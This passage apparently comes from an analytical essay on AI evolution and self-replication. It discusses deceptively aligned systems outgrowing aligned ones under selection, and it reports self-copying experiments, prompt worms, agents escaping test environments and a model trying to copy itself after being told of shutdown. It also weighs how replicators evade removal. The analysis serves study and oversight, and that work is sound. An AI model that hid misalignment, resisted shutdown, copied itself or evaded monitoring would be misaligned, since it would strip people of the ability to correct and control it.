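|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.10 | 0% | 1.10 |
| Openly self-directed | 1.20 | 10% | 1.08 |
| Apparently aligned | 1.15 | 1% | 1.14 |

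The third type, which only appears aligned, wins because the operator removes systems. Without any removal, it would have lost to the openly self-directed systems. Removing every openly self-directed system would not help the aligned ones, because they would still grow more slowly than the third type. The operator would do better to improve detection, because the aligned systems would win if it removed more than 4.3% of the third type in each round.

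If the third type starts as 1% of an otherwise aligned population, it needs about 134 rounds to reach half. That takes about 11 years if a round lasts a month, but less than five months if it lasts a day. The operator can use this time to look for better tests, if someone suspects there is something to find.

Stricter enforcement can also make matters worse by removing aligned systems by mistake. Suppose that keeping up appearances takes more resources, so that the third type grows by a factor of only 1.09, or 1.08 after removal. Aligned systems, which grow by 1.10, then outgrow it. But if the operator adopts a stricter rule that also removes 3% of aligned systems, their growth falls to 1.07 and the third type outgrows them.

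Lo and Zhao add that alignment may not last once the control that produced it ends. Suppose the operator in the example removes all the apparently aligned systems and all but 1% of the openly self-directed ones, and then stops. The self-directed systems return to growing by a factor of 1.20 per round and make up half the population after about 53 rounds. To prevent this without further removals, people would have to keep making at least 9% more copies of the aligned systems than those systems would otherwise leave.

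## What spreads today: self-copying AI systems and contagious messages

Lo and Zhao's formulas assume that AI systems already reproduce largely by themselves. In practice, people start nearly every copy of an AI model, on computers they own or rent. People would lose some control over copying if AI systems could start copies without them. They could also lose control over what AI systems write if some of that text led users and other AI systems to pass it on.

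Self-replication here means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself without a human carrying out the steps, even if a human asked for the copy.

### Four abilities

To copy itself, an AI system must buy or take computing power, get hold of its own weights, start the copy on the new machine, and keep it running after people begin looking for it. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, measured these abilities separately.

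RepliBench tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, this fell to 9 families.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but outside a test, the first failure might alert someone.

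The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread, and extract weights from lightly protected systems. They struggled to pass companies' customer identity checks and to set up lasting copies. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but thought the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these weak areas or had human help.

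Some systems don't need the missing abilities. A system built on a model with public weights can download them instead of stealing them. It also needs no money or proof of identity if it runs on other people's machines without their knowledge. CleverHans, a computer security research group, describes an experimental worm of this kind. It ran a language model small enough for a single graphics processor on machines it had already taken over. The owners of such machines would pay for the electricity.

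### Palisade's network tests

The first widely reported case of an AI model copying itself came from Fudan University in China in December 2024. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers told two models with public weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to make working copies of themselves. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. Neither had to break into another computer, so the study mainly tested whether a model could start a copy of itself.

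In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a study that included the break-in. The researchers put AI agents in a closed network of machines with planted security flaws. They told the agents to get into another machine and install a copy of themselves there.

| Model | What it installed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own weights | 6–19% |
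| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's weights | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's weights | 81% |

Many news reports said success had risen from 6% to 81% in a year. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes these figures from Casanova-Mazet, who was speaking of Anthropic's models. The Decoder gives the starting point as about 5%, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The rise therefore compares an older Claude model with a newer one. Palisade's abstract also includes a 6% figure, but it is the bottom of the range for one of the Qwen models.

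The 81% is Claude's success rate at installing a Qwen model, not at copying itself. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers, where the agent could not reach them, so the researchers used Qwen as a stand-in. Claude's fitness in this test was zero because it left no copies of itself. The next generation would have been a Qwen model, with a much lower success rate.

Palisade Research reports that a successful copy can repeat the process on a new machine. Whether the chain grows depends on how many machines each copy can try. At a success rate of 33%, a copy has to try about three machines, on average, to make one new copy. At 6%, it has to try about 17, and each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice.

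Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity who was not involved, thought this was probably the first time an AI model had shown that it could break into a server and copy itself there. But he told The Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected a company with even moderate monitoring to do much better, partly because sending 100 gigabytes across a network for each new copy would be very noticeable.

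Size is a strong objection for the largest models but a weaker one for a model like the smaller Qwen, whose 27 billion weights would take up about 14 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each. Monitoring is the bigger gap in the study, which tested whether agents could install copies but not whether the copies could survive a search for them. The study therefore does not establish the claim by Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI system.

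### TV boxes and a much larger model

A small model could run on machines that hardly anyone monitors. In a research post for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across internet-connected household devices. Their evidence comes from separate experiments that each tested a different part of the process.

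One experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) describes how researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

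That is about 1,400 tokens an hour, so an agent that had to write 30,000 tokens to set up one copy would need about 21 hours. The boxes would also have to stay connected. If each had a 99% chance of staying online for a whole day, all 15 would do so on only 86% of days, so the system would need a way to replace a lost box.

Another experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters), could get a model running on unfamiliar equipment. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. Several of the types listed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* are far more powerful than a television or an oven, including server processors and a high-end graphics card.

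To test the spread, the researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They started an agent on one computer and told it to reach the others and install a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other model with public weights in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

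But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. Tom's Hardware points out that it ran on a separate server throughout, and that the model it installed was Llama 3.1 8B, roughly a hundredth of its size. The experiment therefore had the same limitation as Palisade's test of Claude, since only a model too large for the devices could do the whole job.

The target machines in Anthropic's test required no login, and the company's post describes the result as an upper bound on real-world success, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. Anthropic also stressed that it had not shown an AI system spreading by itself across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

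Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." He objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, and that the researchers had told them to spread and had deliberately left the machines open.

It is fair to object that nobody in the experiment saw a small model replicate itself. The objection that the systems were instructed to replicate matters less, because a criminal who released such a system would also tell it to spread. Poorly secured machines are also common. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, has infected more than two million, most of them Android TV boxes. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) makes a different criticism, that the threat is less novel than it seems. Kimwolf supports this,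 since ordinary malware can already take over these devices and needs far less memory than an AI model does.

An AI system might do better than ordinary malware on devices its creators had never seen. The forecast that this could happen soon assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate, in which case Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. A small model that equals GLM-5.2 on most tasks might still fail at a long series of steps where one mistake ruins the rest, and it would run very slowly.

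### Could people remove it faster than it spread?

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. They also expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. Owners and internet providers would have time to respond.

La Nouvelle Tribune reports how quickly infections ended in Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% without any notification. If infections disappeared at a steady rate, about 16.5% of the remaining infections ended each day under quarantine and about 9.2% without notification.

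Suppose that a replicator would double every five days if nobody removed it, which is growth by a factor of 1.149 a day. The two removal rates have opposite results:

- Without notification, the daily factor is 1.149 × 0.908 = 1.043, so the number of copies doubles about every 16 days.
- With quarantine, the daily factor is 1.149 × 0.835 = 0.959, so the number halves about every 17 days.

To outgrow the quarantine, the replicator would have to double in less than about 3.8 days. This assumes people could recognise and remove an AI replicator as easily as Mirai, which is optimistic if the replicator can change its behaviour. But even a replicator without a central off switch can die out if enough separate owners and companies remove their copies quickly enough.

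### Self-replication in safety policies

Some AI developers have published policies that set thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. Self-replication was prominent in the early policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for stricter safeguards once a model succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs of self-replication. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, placed a model that could survive and replicate in the wild at its highest level of risk.

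In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and moved autonomous replication to a list of research categories, which the company studies but has set no thresholds for. One argument for such a change is that replication does little harm by itself, and that the serious damage would come from what the copies could do, such as carry out cyberattacks. A counterargument is that a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model cannot withdraw copies it cannot locate.

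A threshold also applies only to the company that adopts it. The models that installed their own weights in Palisade's tests were Qwen models, which anyone can download. Stricter rules for Claude or GPT would not have affected them. For models like these, a threshold has to apply before the developer publishes the weights.

### Prompts that pass between AI agents

Text can spread through AI systems without any model copying itself to another computer. The replicator is then a message, and its hosts are the companies and users whose systems process it. This requires much less than a model copying itself does, because the system that receives the message is already running, so nobody has to move a large file or find a powerful computer.

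In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed that a message could spread from one AI email assistant to another. They designed the message to make an assistant include it in what it sent next, and the assistants that received it passed it on in turn. They named it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari found that similar messages could spread through groups of cooperating agents, and that labelling text from other agents greatly reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards.

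These messages work like the chain letter "Copy me!", but an AI agent may obey one even if it gives no reason, because the agent has trouble telling its user's instructions apart from instructions in a document it is reading. But in these studies, the messages spread only in test systems, and researchers had written them. The studies tested whether a message would spread, not whether versions that spread better would arise and replace it.

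Agents that rewrite the messages they pass on could introduce variation, but the rewriting would usually damage the message. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of retellings, only about a third of the facts in a news article survived. A message that lost its request to be copied would stop spreading, while versions that worded the request in a way that models preserve would last longer. This is a plausible route to selection, but showing that it happens would take an experiment with many competing messages.

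AI agents have also passed messages to one another outside such studies. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the agents left notes for other agents as they did so.

The notes show that the agents communicated, but not that any message spread because of its own features. The agents took part in the same break-in, so several could have reached the same idea separately. To find out, investigators would have to trace particular wording from agent to agent and check whether that wording affected how often agents passed the message on.

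### Chatbot characters that users repost

People can also do the copying. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described users who posted the writings of their chatbot characters online. She had looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Most of the characters came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and many kept returning to the same subjects, including spirals, AI consciousness and AI rights. Some posts contained prompts, which Lopez called "seeds", that other people could give to their own chatbots to bring out a similar character.

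In the terms used here, a seed is the replicator and the character is its vehicle. More users might repost a seed that produces a more appealing character. Users also introduce variation when they edit a seed's text or ask the chatbot to improve it. This loop meets the requirements for evolution if the edits survive reposting and affect how often people repost the seed.

Public posts show that users were sharing such prompts, but the evidence of how far any prompt spread is mostly anecdotal. Lopez looked for striking cases and classified them herself. Her essay has no count of how many people tried a seed, how many got a similar character, or how many of those posted a seed of their own. Without these numbers, nobody can say whether the average seed led to more than one new seed.

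The similarity between the characters is also weak evidence of copying. Sperber's crooked star kept its shape because each person already knew how to draw a star. Similarly, one model talking to thousands of lonely or mystically inclined users might produce the same character repeatedly, even without a seed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding a seed to some new chats and an unrelated text of the same length to others, then comparing how often the character appeared.

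If the character comes mainly from the model, the developer has more control over it than the users do. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. After complaints from people who missed the old model, the company restored it to paying customers within days and retired it from ChatGPT only in February 2026. OpenAI could have stopped running GPT-4o at any time, but its customers' attachment delayed the decision. This is a small example of the "will not" half of the fourth premise, although the users complained for many reasons, and most had probably never seen a seed.

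### Copying on instruction, copying unprompted and evolving

The successful copies at Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic all began with an instruction from a researcher. The Decoder notes that Palisade's study tested the ability to self-replicate, not the propensity to do so. But a person may need to give the instruction only once. Palisade's agents installed their prompt along with the model, so each new copy started with the same instruction. A model with no propensity of its own to spread could therefore keep spreading long after the person who released it had lost interest.

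The evidence of unprompted copying is much weaker. Futurism mentions a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after researchers told it they were shutting it down. The attempt took place inside a test and left no copy running elsewhere. Live Science reports that a December 2025 study by researchers linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The agent obtained resources nobody had offered it, one of the four abilities, but Live Science does not report that it copied itself. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that he knew of no case in the wild of malware spreading with its own language model.

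An AI system that copied itself unprompted would still not be evolving if every copy were the same. The Anthropic experiment that comes closest to evolution had copies of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for later copies about how to get a model running. Nolan reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and that later generations reached up to 84%. According to Digital Trends, the improvement took five generations. The model's weights never changed, so the improvement came from the notes.

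This meets the requirement of inherited variation, in the Lamarckian form that Hintze described. The reported results do not show selection, because no set of notes had to compete with another. Later copies did better because they had more notes to read.

Outside the test, such notes could determine whether a line of copies dies out or spreads. If each copy gets two chances to set up a successor, a 45% success rate leaves 0.9 successors on average and the line dies out, while an 84% rate leaves 1.68 and the line grows. Notes that helped copies succeed would become common even if they also contained mistakes or advice on avoiding removal. Researchers could test this by starting several lines with different notes and checking which notes were still in use many generations later. They would have good reason to run the test inside a simulated computer, as Ray did with Tierra.

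## What roles humans might keep

AI systems that copied themselves and evolved outside human control might still need people. Since Butler's time, writers have suggested several roles people could have, which differ mainly in who controls whose reproduction.

| Role | Who controls reproduction | What each side needs from the other | Control people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supplier | Machines control their own copying, and people have children as before | Machines need electricity and repairs, and people want the machines' services | They can cut off the supply, if enough of them act together |
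| Caretaker | People do the work of making machines but don't choose the designs | Machines need builders and repairers, and people want the products or the wages | Each person can refuse a task |
| Breeder | People decide which machines to copy | Machines need people's approval, and people want useful machines | Control of copying |
| Part of a larger individual | A rule links the copying of AI to the birth of children | Each eventually needs the other to reproduce | Mostly held by whoever writes the rule |
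| Displaced competitor | Each side reproduces separately | Machines need nothing from people, but both need land and energy | At most, control of a few single machines |

Humans clearly keep control of copying only as breeders, and even then they can select for traits they didn't intend to. In the other roles, their position depends on what the machines need from them and for how long.

### The comparison with mitochondria

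Blackmore suggested in 2014 that machines might absorb people much as a microbe absorbed free-living bacteria more than a billion years ago. Those bacteria became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. People would go on living ordinary lives and building better machines, while the important thinking happened in systems they could not understand. In 2010, she had pointed out that machines still needed people to run the power stations, but she expected the human role to keep shrinking.

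She doubts that people could resist the machines' demand for resources "without depriving ourselves of the communication technologies we so love", but people could choose to give up those technologies.

The comparison with mitochondria also makes the human position look safer than it is. When a cell divides, each daughter cell receives some of its mitochondria. A line of cells that damaged its mitochondria would run short of energy and leave fewer descendants, so selection among cells protects mitochondria.

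Copying an AI system doesn't produce any people. The new copy relies on existing people for electricity, and they were raised for other reasons. A system that wore out its workers could find new ones, much as a parasite that spreads between unrelated hosts can leave a dying one behind.

Suppose 1,000 AI-run companies of equal size hire from the same population. One raises its output by 5% by working its staff so hard that they have fewer children. A generation later the whole workforce is slightly smaller, but that company bears only about a thousandth of the loss. If the company could hire only the children of its own staff, it would bear the whole loss. Mitochondria are in that safer position, unlike workers in an open labour market.

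A cell may no longer need even its mitochondria if it can get its energy in another way. According to *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, many eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as animals, plants and fungi) have lost the mitochondria their ancestors had.

Mitochondria also survived, but they are no longer independent. They lost most of their genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls much of what they do. By the standard of fitness they are very successful, since every human body contains huge numbers of them. If the comparison with humans were exact, people would survive in large numbers but control very little.

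### Caretakers in *Erewhon*

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), people play a more active part in the machines' reproduction. A traveller finds a country that has banned most machinery and reads the treatise that persuaded its people to ban it. Butler says in the preface to a later edition that he wrote his 1863 newspaper letter before any other part of the book.

"The Book of the Machines", a treatise within Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, answers the objection that machines can't reproduce because people have to make them. It points out that red clover depends on bumblebees to reproduce, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. To the objection that a machine usually makes machines of a different kind, it replies that a butterfly doesn't directly produce a butterfly either, since its egg first becomes a caterpillar. It grants that machines have only "the germ of a true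 reproductive system" so far, but suggests that they could soon make great progress.

The treatise also describes people who already spend their lives serving machines, such as the stokers who feed steam engines and the miners who dig the coal. They keep the machines running and help make more of them, but few decide what the next machine will be like.

A technician who installs processors in a data centre is a caretaker in this sense. The company that decides which models to run on those processors is a breeder. An economy could therefore employ millions of people to look after AI systems while only a few people controlled which ones were copied. If AI systems took over those decisions, most of the caretakers might not notice any change in their work.

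Butler's Erewhonians took back control by destroying every machine invented in the previous 271 years and banning new ones, but only after a civil war that is said to have killed half the population. The story is satire, but it raises a serious question about how much people would suffer if they stopped looking after machines they had come to rely on.

### When dependence gives people power

A machine's need for human work doesn't by itself give the workers any power. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1918 and could not have managed without them, but the animals had no way to stop work together and bargain. Farmers then replaced them with tractors, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

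People can bargain, but they need to act together and be hard to replace. British coal miners caused power cuts when they went on strike in 1972, because most of the country's power stations burned coal. By the time they went on strike again in 1984, the government had built up large stocks of coal and could burn more oil. Many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working. The power stations stayed on, and the strike failed after a year.

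The same two conditions would apply to people who supplied energy to machines. In a hypothetical example, 100 power companies sell equal amounts of electricity to data centres, which can keep running on 80% of it. If 20 companies refuse to sell, the data centres keep running and those companies lose their customers. At least 21 must refuse to have any effect. If each company had a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of at least 21 refusals would be less than 1 in 1,000. The companies would need an agreement or a law to coordinate their refusals.

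Their task becomes harder as machines take over power companies.

| Companies that machines run | Companies that people run | Share of human-run companies that must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 21% |
| 50 | 50 | 42% |
| 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 80 | 20 | Even 100% is not enough |

In this example, people lose all their leverage while they still run a fifth of the supply. The loss would be easy to miss, because nothing visible happens when the number of human-run companies falls from 21 to 20.

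Refusing to supply power would hurt people as well. Hospitals, water pumps and payment systems all need electricity, and some may come to need AI. A city would be in trouble within days of losing power, while a model's weights can stay on a disk for months. But nothing can copy the weights while the machines are off, and somebody has to switch them back on. People could make the threat to cut power more believable by ensuring that essential services can run without AI and that power can be cut to the data centres alone.

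Lo and Zhao also found in their model of coexistence that machines' dependence on people protected people only while the machines could not recover from failures without them. People would therefore need to use this leverage before machines can run power stations and factories by themselves. They could use it to secure a more durable protection, such as a legal requirement that humans approve each new copy.

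### A person and an AI as one individual

The mitochondrion comparison fails because copying an AI system doesn't reproduce the people it relies on. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has described an arrangement that would link the copying of AI systems to human reproduction. He compares it with evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately became parts of something that reproduces as a whole. The complex cell, for example, formed from two kinds of microbe.

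In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that people and AI could begin such a transition very soon. He imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents onto a new device for each of their children. Children would then inherit an AI system as well as genes. If some combinations of person and AI led to larger families than others, selection would act on the combinations. The AI would depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects people to come to depend on the AI later.

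He supports this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one with a red fluorescent protein and the other with a green one. The researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the mixtures and used each to start two new ones, transferring about 100 cells each time. The green strain grew faster, so when they chose the mixtures at random, it had taken over every well after 35 rounds. But when they chose the mixtures closest to an equal balance, both strains were still there at the end.

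The experiment shows that selection among groups can overcome competition inside them. But the researchers acted as breeders, deciding which groups would reproduce. In Rainey's scheme, whoever wrote the inheritance law would have the power to set the rules. He warns that a government or a religious group could use the devices to push people's behaviour towards its own goals.

Time is another difficulty. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, but 35 human generations would take about a thousand years. Rainey answers the objection that hammers also affect human fitness by pointing out that AI, unlike a hammer, learns from its user and responds immediately. But an AI system that does this would change a great deal between one human generation and the next. If developers updated it every month, it would go through about 360 versions in 30 years, and family size would have little influence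 on which versions lasted.

The link between AI and family size would also be easy to break. Suppose that a certain AI assistant reduces its users' families by a tenth, but is attractive to children who choose their own assistant. They pick it 1.5 times as often as its share of users would suggest. If *s* is the share of children who choose for themselves, then while the assistant is rare, each generation multiplies its share by about

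0.9(1 − *s*) + 1.5*s* = 0.9 + 0.6*s*

This is greater than 1 when *s* is above one sixth. If five in six families obeyed an inheritance law, it would therefore only just hold back an assistant that reduced human reproduction. Rainey makes a related point about mitochondria, which animals usually inherit from only one parent. He thinks inheriting them from both would cause conflicts that harm the offspring.

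### The 2025 proposal and Rainey's revision

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, proposed a broader version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of their article. The opening describes a hypothetical AI system that is part of institutions worldwide, advises people and probably changes its own code, but doesn't reproduce.

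The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labor in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI would handle information. The early signs mentioned in the announcement are AI's influence on whom people choose as partners, what careers they have and what education they can get. Such influence doesn't show that selection has begun to act on people and AI together.

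Hochberg is fairly relaxed about the prospect. He says that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That stability may not benefit the parts, since a body is more stable than a loose group of cells partly because it kills cells that stop cooperating. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process towards cooperation while keeping human agency. These aims may conflict, since the parts lost autonomy in every transition that Rainey and Hochberg use as a model.

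Rainey (2026) revises the proposal in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He now says that an AI system that doesn't reproduce could change how people evolve, but would not form a new individual with them, because no offspring would inherit the combination. That leaves two ways for a new individual to form. AI systems could become an independent line of replicators and later merge with people, as the two microbes did. Or people could build AI into their own line of inheritance, as in the example of devices that parents copy for their children.

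Rainey calls the second route "autogenic", meaning that the new part comes from within the line that absorbs it. He considers it the clearest candidate for a transition of this kind. He thinks people might not recognise the transition because they would still see the AI as a tool. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that his paper sets out what such a transition would require but doesn't predict that it will happen.

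A replicator doesn't necessarily serve the interests of the lineage it came from. Rainey's example is the facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils, a cancer that began in one animal's cells but now spreads from devil to devil and evolves separately from its hosts. A part that stays within the whole may also take control of it. Complex cells formed from two microbes, one of which gave rise to the nucleus while the other became the mitochondria. Rainey warns that people could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they made the AI.

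Rainey suggests that companies could be an early case. They compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were all in an AI system, someone could copy that system into a new office and hire new people to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one, and competition could favour the AI systems used to found the most successful companies. He expects such companies to hire and keep people who follow the AI's routines.

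This example raises the problem with the mitochondrion comparison again. The companies would recruit people rather than reproduce them, so an AI system could spread without its employees having any children. Its success would depend on a supply of suitable workers, but it would have no more reason to protect that supply than any other employer does.

People can depend on AI without being controlled by it. A driver may find a navigation system indispensable, for example, and still decide where to go. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026), a response to Rainey and Hochberg, distinguishes five levels of involvement with AI, from occasional use to a shared memory that the person and the AI both maintain and revise. Shi says nobody has yet shown that the highest level exists.

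Shi wants designers to preserve the user's ability to reject or delete what an AI system supplies. This would keep the user in control of a single system, but it would not determine which AI systems spread through the population, so it would not stop the kind of selection that Rainey describes.

### Losing to a competitor

People could also end up with no role. Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems over humans, and the treatise in *Erewhon* warns that machines will eventually replace people. One population can displace another without attacking it. Rainey mentions that grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom through what he calls a largely ecological process.

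AI systems could shrink the human population without preventing anyone from having children, by outbidding or outmanoeuvring people for land, energy and other resources. Farm horses declined in a similar way, because owners had no reason to feed and breed animals they no longer used. But unlike horses, whose breeding farmers controlled, people decide for themselves whether to have children, and can often pay for them with income that doesn't come from work.

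Comparing workers replaced by AI to horses replaced by engines leaves out ownership and law. Unlike horses, people own the power stations and computers and decide what the law allows. If an AI system could do every job better than a person, workers would lose their wages, but the system's owner would become richer. Humans as a whole would lose out only if ownership no longer gave them control, for example because the owners could not understand or reverse what their systems were doing.

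A few owners might also keep control while everyone else lost it. These owners would then use their machines to displace most people. That could be disastrous for those displaced, but it would be an ordinary human struggle for power, and the remedies would be political.

### Can people rebel against replicators?

Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* hopefully: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." People can imagine the future, so they can reject something that spreads well now but will harm them later. He later gave contraception as an everyday example of this rebellion, because couples who use it enjoy sex without reproducing, which is what sex evolved for.

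The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). The robots of his title are people, who evolved as vehicles for copying genes. He argues that fast, automatic mental processes often serve that copying, while slower reasoning lets people notice when their own interests differ. A taste for sugar, for example, helped people's ancestors survive but now makes many people ill, and they can decide to eat less of it.

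Stanovich accepts that the beliefs people reason with are memes, which may themselves be harmful. He recommends testing them a few at a time, the way sailors replace a ship's planks at sea. He is especially suspicious of beliefs that discourage people from examining them.

Blackmore disagrees with Dawkins that people can rebel against replicators, for two reasons. She claims that nobody can control an evolutionary process from the inside. She also thinks the inner self that would do the rebelling is an illusion, a story the brain builds about itself. On this view, a decision to resist one meme is just the effect of genes and other memes.

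But people don't need an inner self to control something. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without one. In reply to a reader, Blackmore herself wrote that what matters in evolution is "what we copy or don't copy", whether or not people are conscious of doing it. If a brain predicts that a program will cause harm and declines to copy it, the program leaves fewer copies, whether or not the brain has an inner self.

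Her claim about controlling evolution from the inside is stronger, because one person's rebellion has little effect on a population. Couples who use contraception to remain childless override their genes, but the next generation inherits its genes from other people. Similarly, someone who refuses to use an AI system keeps control of their own affairs, but the system keeps spreading among everyone else.

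People would have to rebel together to change the population. Dawkins thought that people's foresight allowed them to make agreements in their long-term interest, but he warned that such agreements were always close to collapse because each member could gain by cheating. Some have lasted, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People liked the refrigerators and spray cans that used these chemicals, but manufacturers had found substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. An agreement to stop copying a useful AI system would be easier to keep if a safer system could do the same work.

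People would also have to recognise which systems to reject. Stanovich's method depends on having some beliefs sound enough to test the others against. Someone who learned about AI systems mainly from those systems would have few such beliefs. To judge whether an assistant was serving them, they would need information that didn't come through it, such as tests by independent researchers or records of what the assistant had done.
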